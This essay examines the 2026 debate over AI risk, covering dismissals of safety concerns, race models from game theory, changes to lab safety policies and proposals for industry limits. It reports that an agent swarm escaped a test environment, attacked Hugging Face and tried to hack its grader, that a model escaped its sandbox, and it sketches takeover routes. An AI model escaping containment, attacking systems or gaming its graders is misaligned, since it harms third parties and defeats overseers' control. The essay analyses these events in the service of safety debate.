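# Why AI developers play down safety concerns, and what their arguments do to the debate on precaution

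## Who is arguing about AI risk, and what counts as dismissing it

The debate over AI risk is about how much harm advanced AI could do and how much people should give up to prevent it. Participants include frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), their investors and suppliers, governments, and researchers outside the industry. Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Precaution means accepting losses or delay to reduce a serious harm before anyone knows how likely it is.

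Opponents of precaution reply that people need powerful AI soon, that the danger is small, that China would win if the United States slowed down, or that those who warn about AI profit from the warnings. Each reply can be a serious argument or a way to avoid addressing the case for precaution, and the difference is easiest to see in a particular case.

### September 2026

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that several OpenAI leaders, including the chief executive Sam Altman, said at the start of September 2026 that AI was speeding into a scary and uncontrollable phase. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were racing toward a superintelligence that improves itself,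 and were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is unclear whether the estimate assumes a future without proper safeguards. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that it does and that Hubinger considers current risks low, but the sentence Stanciuc quotes has no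 such condition. Either way, the estimate is one informed person's judgment and isn't based on a data set.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer. The second is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks that in 6 to 12 months a stronger swarm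 with the same faults might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Altman and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, endorsed the essay that weekend. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Altman agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators.

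President Trump responded a day later, at a golf tournament in Ireland, by blaming "negative forces" for predicting things that he said won't happen, according to *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). On 14 September he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax in a series of social media posts, and asked why any industry's leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports these remarks, along with support from the House Speaker, Mike Johnson. The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Trump assuring the crowd over speakerphone that robots would not be taking over. Huang calls the extinction warning nonsense in the summary at the top of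 Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the Vice President likened the companies' request for regulation to a Trojan horse.

Trump repeated this position at the United Nations on 22 September, where he promised to encourage AI and not rein it in. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also announced that American government documents would call the technology "super intelligence" from then on. The new name makes the dispute harder to follow, since researchers reserve the term for systems well beyond those people now use.

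### What people fear, and what precaution would involve

The most ordinary fear is misuse, in which a person or government uses a capable system to cause harm and the system follows their instructions. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and Semafor's summary of an earlier essay of his also includes repression by autocratic states.

Loss of control is a different failure, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and they cannot stop or correct it. The attack on Hugging Face was a small-scale example of a system pursuing an unintended goal. Coxon expects this to happen on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his forecast of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

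Extinction is the most extreme outcome of losing control of AI, and forecasters describe two routes to it. In one, a single system cooperates until it is strong enough to take over, then does so suddenly. In the other, people hand economic, political and social functions to AI one after another until they can no longer take them back, without any takeover. Many people who use the word "extinction" also mean a permanent loss of human power that leaves people alive.

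A person can find extinction far-fetched and still want strict rules. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* hold roughly that position. They think the incidents already on record justify tighter oversight but not panic. So even a very good argument against the extinction forecast leaves much of the case for precaution intact.

Precautions vary widely in how much they demand of developers. The least demanding is testing before release, in which a developer checks a model for dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour and holds it back if the results are bad. In an outside audit, a third party does the checking. In the version Amodei proposes, a team from a body such as METR, an independent evaluator, works inside the company with the access of an employee. The team reports incidents, verifies that the company keeps its safety commitments,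 and examines both how the company trains its models and the finished product. His precedent is bank supervision. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

Pacing goes further by deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, through agreements or rules, while training continues. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. He then wants democratic governments to try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, where the main difficulty is verifying compliance.

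In 2023, an open letter proposed pausing the training of more capable models for a time. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the alignment problems that mattered. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models do show the relevant faults, so an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

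Because of these differences, an objection to a pause doesn't automatically apply to an audit. Trump's picture of regulation that bankrupts an industry is hard to apply to a plan that begins with inspections.

The main reason to act before the probability of harm is known is that AI develops faster than governments respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the big AI developers. If lawmaking takes years, a legislature that waits for experts to agree on a probability may find that their estimate no longer applies to the systems in use. The counterargument that delaying AI also harms people deserves a proper hearing.

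### Four responses that people mix up

The split into "doomers" and "boosters" lumps together several things a person may be doing when they resist a warning.

People who play down AI risk may simply disagree with the warnings, for reasons they state, which is very different from refusing to discuss them. For example, the technology journalist Franzen argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If he is wrong about that, he expects people to fight back with comparably powerful AIs that are on their side. He sees a larger danger in humans using AI to kill and oppress one another, which he grants may happen, and he supports international cooperation on safety.

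Franzen's argument has weak points. A very intelligent system need not care about people, and the second line of defence relies on friendly AIs, which Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for building at the level of superintelligence. But readers can find them because Franzen set out the steps of the argument.

Others think the risk is worth taking. Amodei belongs in this group more than his opponents tend to notice. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and that refusing to build it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Someone can hold this position and still think the danger is large. But those who hold it should tell everyone else how much risk they would accept, and on whose behalf. Coxon makes a similar point in complaining that private companies are deciding for the public.

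Playing the risk down is harder to prove, because the speaker admits there is some danger but makes it sound smaller without giving a reason. Vance came close to this. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks while keeping the country ahead of China, so he was not denying that risks exist. But he also said that every new technology mixes risk with benefit and that Americans have no need to fear AI, according to *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像"特洛伊木马"，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The remark about technology is true of both bicycles and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't help anyone judge how dangerous AI is. Pointing out that nobody got hurt in the Hugging Face attack can also play the risk down, if the speaker assumes that future damage will be no worse.

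Dismissal means rejecting the case for precaution without answering it. Calling AI risk a "hoax" is a clear example. Another is the suggestion by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" produces the alarm. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also floated the idea of a coordinated "psyop" timed to the election season. Even if they are right about the funding, OpenAI's agents still attacked Hugging Face, and what a more capable swarm would do is still an open question.

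These labels fit statements better than they fit people. In the same series of posts, Trump argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. This is the race argument, which holds that slowing down or regulating hands victory to a rival. It deserves an answer on its merits, but it doesn't support the word "hoax", because a country can be in a real race toward something dangerous.

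Three questions do most of the sorting:

- Does the speaker state a probability, or a mechanism by which things go wrong or stay safe?
- Does the speaker answer the strongest opposing case, or only the silliest version of it?
- Does the speaker say what evidence would change their mind?

Few people do well on all of these, and a brief remark to reporters leaves little room for any of them, so it is fairer to apply the test to a speaker's considered statements. The test doesn't show who is right, because someone can reason carefully to a false conclusion, or call the risk a hoax and be right by luck. Whether the speaker profits isn't part of the test either, since an argument may be sound even if it has made the speaker rich.

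The warnings need the same treatment. Hubinger's reply to Coxon gives a probability with little explanation of the mechanism. Amodei's essay describes a mechanism and identifies the period he worries about, from about March to September 2027. If agents become far more capable by then and show none of the faults of the July swarm, that should count against his warning. He also explains which developments persuaded him that a slowdown, which he had thought pointless, was necessary. This is some evidence that developments can change his mind again.

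In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. I think the complaint is fair, though Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), does make a useful point about probabilities. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If that's right, an estimate of "10%" or "zero" is incomplete until the speaker says what they assume about safeguards.

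### The main camps

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people predict. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead compounds until nobody can catch up. The leader would then use that advantage to build weapons and defences that neutralise its rivals with little effort. They also expect the leader to keep its own AI under control throughout.

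Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept most of this forecast but reject its last step, because they expect AI to become that powerful before anyone learns how to control it. Adherents of the replacement doctrine doubt that AI will become that powerful. They expect it to take over some or most human tasks, perhaps with mass unemployment and manipulation, but they do not expect it to become a decisive superweapon or cause human extinction.

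The main disagreements are therefore about how powerful AI will become and whether its makers can control it if it becomes very powerful. Accelerationism is the policy of building AI as fast as possible with few or no special limits, and people can support it on the basis of different forecasts. Trump, whom Basu calls an accelerationist from the start, stated the dominance doctrine when he told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins in AI wins. That doctrine is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is nothing to fear, because anyone who expects AI to decide the balance of world power expects it to be enormously powerful and is relying on control to make it safe. The hoax posts contain no argument that AI's makers can control it.

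Real people can fit more than one of these categories, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. They repeatedly cite Amodei's hope that democracies could turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting advantage, but a year later he warned that those in the lead might lose control of what they build.

People in the AI industry are also divided. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed pacing, but the head of the company that supplies the industry's chips dismissed the extinction warning. Inside Anthropic, Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but one left the industry and the other kept working. Coxon says many researchers who see the danger clearly keep working because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

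## Why competition rewards moving fast and saying it is safe

Coxon described researchers who see the danger but keep working because a competitor would otherwise move faster. They may be reasoning well. Even when each company responds sensibly to its rivals, all of them can end up with an outcome that none of them wanted. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain when this happens, what would prevent it, and why developers' beliefs about their rivals and about the danger matter so much.

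### The race model

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. After that, only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

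A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level s, and one of them considers cutting it by a tiny amount ε:

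- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and a working AI is worth e more in its own hands than in a rival's. So it gains εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. So it loses ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams (n) or more enmity (e) makes disaster more likely. A larger µ makes it less likely, because teams gain little by cutting corners when skill decides the race.

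The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other, in a way that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut precautions because they would probably lose otherwise. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can take every precaution when it is far ahead, but cuts them when a rival is close behind. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when µ = 2, where skill can add up to two points to a team's score and dropping all precautions adds only one.

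| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. Full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

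Nobody knows the real values of µ or e, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out governments, customers and any chance to change course halfway. It is useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, and for suggesting remedies. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging rival projects and favouring kinds of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise by developers to share out extraordinary profits, which gives them less reason to take risks because even the losers would get a share.

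In newer models, the race unfolds over time. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race of many rounds in which careful developers lose some of their payoff each round and advance more slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a single risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

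That last result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safest, probably because their teams move once and can't make agreements, so they can use knowledge only to decide when to gamble. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues themselves remark that secrecy can get in the way of trust. In practice, the most capable models are often ones that nobody outside the company has used, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay before outsiders can observe what AI firms have built internally.

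Racing also takes time away from safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain this with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer is safe as long as its "safety range", the level of capability it can handle safely, stays above its "capability frontier", the level it has reached. When the frontier is about to overtake the range, the developer has to hold back. Competition makes holding back harder and gives researchers less time to study systems at each level before stronger ones arrive.

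### A worked example with two labs

A smaller game with hypothetical numbers shows how talk about AI can affect this competition. Two equally skilled labs each choose to be careful or fast. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. The chance of disaster is 2% if the winner was careful and 20% if it was fast. A fast lab beats a careful one 90% of the time.

If both labs are careful, each wins half the time and avoids disaster 98% of the time, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast lab can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the careful one 0.1 × 0.98, or about 0.10. If both are fast, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

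So a lab does better by being fast whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, the lab gets 0.72 by being fast and 0.49 by being careful; if the rival is fast, it gets 0.40 rather than 0.10. Both therefore race and end up with 0.40 each, though they would have had 0.49 each if both had been careful. People outside the labs fare much worse, because the danger to them rises from 2% to 20% and they have no share in the prize. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it.

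Now suppose each lab values a rival's safe victory at 0.8, almost as much as its own. The third column of this table shows the results.

| This lab, its rival | Rival's win worth 0 | Rival's win worth 0.8 | Worth 0.8, and labs think racing is only 2% risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fast, careful | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Fast, fast | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Careful, fast | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

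A lab with a careful rival now prefers to be careful too, because being careful is worth 0.88 to it and moving fast is worth 0.80. The labs are still self-interested, but each has less to lose from coming second, so a higher risk of disaster is no longer worth taking. A lab's preference changes once a rival's victory is worth about 0.59 to it.

Goodwill alone doesn't prevent a race, though. A lab that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too (0.72 versus 0.67). Racing by both labs and caution by both labs are each stable, and which one they reach depends on whether each can trust the other to be careful. So inspectors and published data could matter even among companies that all sincerely want to slow down.

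Two arguments can make the labs race again. The first is that the rival must not win. Persuading a lab that its rival's victory would be a catastrophe pushes the value it places on that victory from 0.8 back towards 0, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The second is that the danger is small. In the last column, the labs believe that racing carries the same 2% risk as careful work. Going fast against a careful rival is then worth 0.96, compared with 0.88 for staying careful, so both race. They would still do so if they put the risk of racing at anything below about 11%.

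If the labs are right that racing is safe, it does no harm. If the true risk is still 20%, each lab expects 0.88 from a race when the real figure is 0.72. The labs would find this mistake hard to notice, because 0.88 is also what each expected from mutual care. The arithmetic doesn't show who is right about the risk, but it does show that underestimating it has consequences for people who never shared the labs' belief.

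One lab that believes racing is nearly safe is enough to start a race. It goes fast, and its rival then does better by going fast too, although it still puts the risk at 20%. If the rival holds back anyway, the optimistic lab wins nine times out of ten. So competition tends to put the people who expect little danger in the lead, even if everyone is honest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this worry, citing a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Several of the projects were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey is old and includes many projects that were never near the frontier, but only one serious competitor needs to dismiss safety concerns to change what the others do.

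A lab in a race also has reasons to reassure people who aren't its competitors. Staff may leave if they think the work is reckless, and legislators may intervene. But the lab has no such reason to reassure its rivals, because it benefits when they are frightened and careful. There is therefore reason to suspect a lab's warnings as well as its reassurances.

### What labs have written into their policies

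Developers' own safety policies show that they take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model, or in the most serious cases before it goes on developing one. It deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A section called "Marginal risk" considers what happens if another developer releases a system with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

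- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics, including Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to this clause when it appeared. They focused on OpenAI's warning that "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's announcement of the policy, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, states the conditions directly after that sentence, so the sentence sounds worse alone than in context.

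The conditions rule out the step-by-step undercutting that Armstrong and colleagues feared, because OpenAI may not let its safeguards fall below those of the rival it is reacting to. But OpenAI may still lower them to just above those of the least careful developer with a comparable model, and any other company with the same clause could follow.

The marginal-risk argument also works better for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get help with a bioweapon from an unguarded model, a second unguarded model may add little risk. But every additional badly guarded system is another one that might escape human control. The clause covers both dangers, since AI that improves itself is one of the three categories OpenAI tracks. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them,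 and a board committee oversees the decisions.

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this remark and the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

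Competition wasn't the only reason. Anthropic (2026) also explains that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Stronger models came out before longer laboratory studies ended. Some protections at the higher levels were also more than any single company could provide alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

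Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a distinction between what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The public may learn more from these documents than it did from the old policy, but they bind the company less.

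Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its promises. Both can be right. A promise that a company has reserved the right to revise is still useful to a rival deciding whether to be careful, but it is much less useful once the company has revised it.

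### "Better us than them" and the race to the top

Safety-minded developers often argue that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it should be people who worry about the danger. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is a version of this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested no single company could slow down without regulation.

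The two-lab example partly supports this argument. When both labs race, the chance of disaster is 20%. If only one becomes careful, it gives up most of its chance of winning and loses nine times out of ten, so the chance of disaster falls only to about 18%.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. This argument can be valid, but only if Anthropic's own racing is safer than its rival's. Suppose the worried lab carries a 10% risk of disaster when it races and its rival carries 20%. If both race, the chance of disaster averages 15%. If the worried lab becomes careful, its reckless rival nearly always wins and the chance rises to about 18%.

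Any lab can argue that it should keep going because it is more responsible than its rivals, but the labs can't all be right. The argument also assumes that a rival's speed doesn't depend on whether the responsible lab races. If the rival hurries because that lab is close behind, the responsible lab is adding to the danger, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where an extra team usually makes things worse. An outsider would want evidence beyond the lab's own opinion that it really is safer when it races.

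Anthropic answers the worry about adding a competitor with the idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's higher standards encourage its rivals to improve theirs. There is some evidence for this. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and some companies installed similar filters against bioweapons requests. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frameworks of this kind. But Anthropic is assessing its own influence, and pressure from governments or the public might have produced some of these changes anyway.

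The precautions that spread were mostly ones that labs could adopt without much sacrifice. Anthropic introduced the protections for its third safety level in May 2025 and found that it could do so alone at reasonable cost. The two-lab example suggests why the size of the sacrifice matters so much. If a fast lab beat a careful one only 55% of the time, each lab would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, even if it cared nothing for the rival's success. A race to the top can work for precautions that hardly slow anyone down, but it is much less likely to produce a long delay in training, the kind of precaution Amodei now wants.

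Yet labs have sometimes slowed down on their own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by reward and penalty. OpenAI later said that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

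These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever gives up speed. They fit a version in which companies' beliefs about risk affect how fast they move, because a model escaping is hard to reconcile with the belief that racing is nearly safe. A short pause also sacrifices much less than permanent caution would. Both companies slowed at around the same time and for similar reasons, so we can learn little from their behaviour about how long either would wait while the other went ahead.

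### Attempts to agree on limits

By September 2026 OpenAI was openly looking for a way to slow the AI race. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) described its appeals in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and Altman talked to his staff about a joint voluntary pause. Siddiqui (2026) points out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with competitors might be difficult.

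In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more definite proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he proposed labs measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words, so lower is better. Labs would agree on limits based partly on this score, and no lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set standard.

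Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. He admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such openness could make a race more dangerous. But it makes sense as a first step towards an agreement, in which each side must be able to see what the other is doing.

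On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a proposal about superintelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also argue that labs must follow shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

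Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In the two-lab example, a lab that values its rival's success still races unless it can trust the rival to be careful, so the proposal lacks what an agreement would most depend on. Downes goes further and calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a commitment to stop at each threshold, but it would be fair if each company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

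Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. It was he who had defended dropping the pause pledge in February because competitors were blazing ahead. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures, and insists that humans must oversee any process in which AI improves itself. He objects to relying on loss alone, for reasons that 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out with figures:

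- Loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
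- A limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The figures make his first objection convincing. But competitors would have to define and verify each added measure, and a dispute about measurement can delay a limit that both sides say they want. Cotra doubts that verification can work yet, because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for outsiders to disprove.

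A company can deliver less than it promised, as OpenAI's dealings with outside evaluators show. In September, Altman pledged to give them the same access as an employee. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors and said that doing so met its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. A competitor deciding whether to trust OpenAI would also notice the shortfall.

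### The antitrust problem

Even companies that trusted each other completely might be afraid to agree to slow down. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to restrict output together, and a promise by the largest AI developers to improve their products more slowly closely resembles such a restriction. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

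Amodei has conceded that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult without government support, and the two-lab example shows why a court could find such an agreement hard to judge. When both labs are careful, each expects 0.49 instead of 0.40, so they profit from restraining each other, as members of a cartel do, while their customers wait longer for better products. Unlike an ordinary cartel, they also reduce the risk of disaster for everyone else from 20% to 2%, and a judge would have to decide whether that benefit is real. Anyone who thinks the danger is small will see the agreement as an ordinary cartel that uses safety as an excuse.

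Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but an exemption might also protect agreements that have little to do with safety. Guidance from regulators might be enough for some purposes if it distinguished sharing safety test results, which needn't slow development, from agreeing on a maximum rate of progress, which is intended to slow it.

Pachocki's proposal may avoid part of the problem, because each lab would adopt the limits individually. But if the labs promise one another less, each has less reason to believe that the others will hold back. A law requiring the same precautions of every developer in the country would make a private agreement between them unnecessary, though it wouldn't bind developers abroad.

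## The argument that humanity needs powerful AI soon

When AI companies slow down, their customers wait longer for better products, and some of those products might be medicines. The necessity argument starts from that cost. It runs as follows:

- Disease, poverty and slow economic growth still do great harm.
- Powerful AI would end much of that harm sooner than people could end it without AI.
- Therefore delaying AI costs lives.

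About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Hardly anyone disputes that harm, and many of the people who worry most about AI share the forecast that it would end much of it sooner. If they are right, delaying AI means that some people will die who could have been saved. Delay may still be the better choice, because it may also prevent deaths. People who use the argument in public often don't weigh these deaths against each other. The philosophers and economists who do weigh them get very different answers, depending on a few assumptions.

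### From Andreessen's essays to 2026

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the argument in two essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he promises an endlessly patient tutor for every child, an AI collaborator for every scientist, faster economic growth and progress towards curing all diseases. He calls the development of AI "a moral obligation". Fortune (2023) pointed out that AI was central to many of the startups he invests in, though his financial interest doesn't make the benefits less real.

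Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen went further. He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI can fix. He writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. If that holds for AI, nearly all the benefits will go to people who don't own AI companies. But the owners would also bear only a small part of the harm from any disaster, which is the externality problem again.

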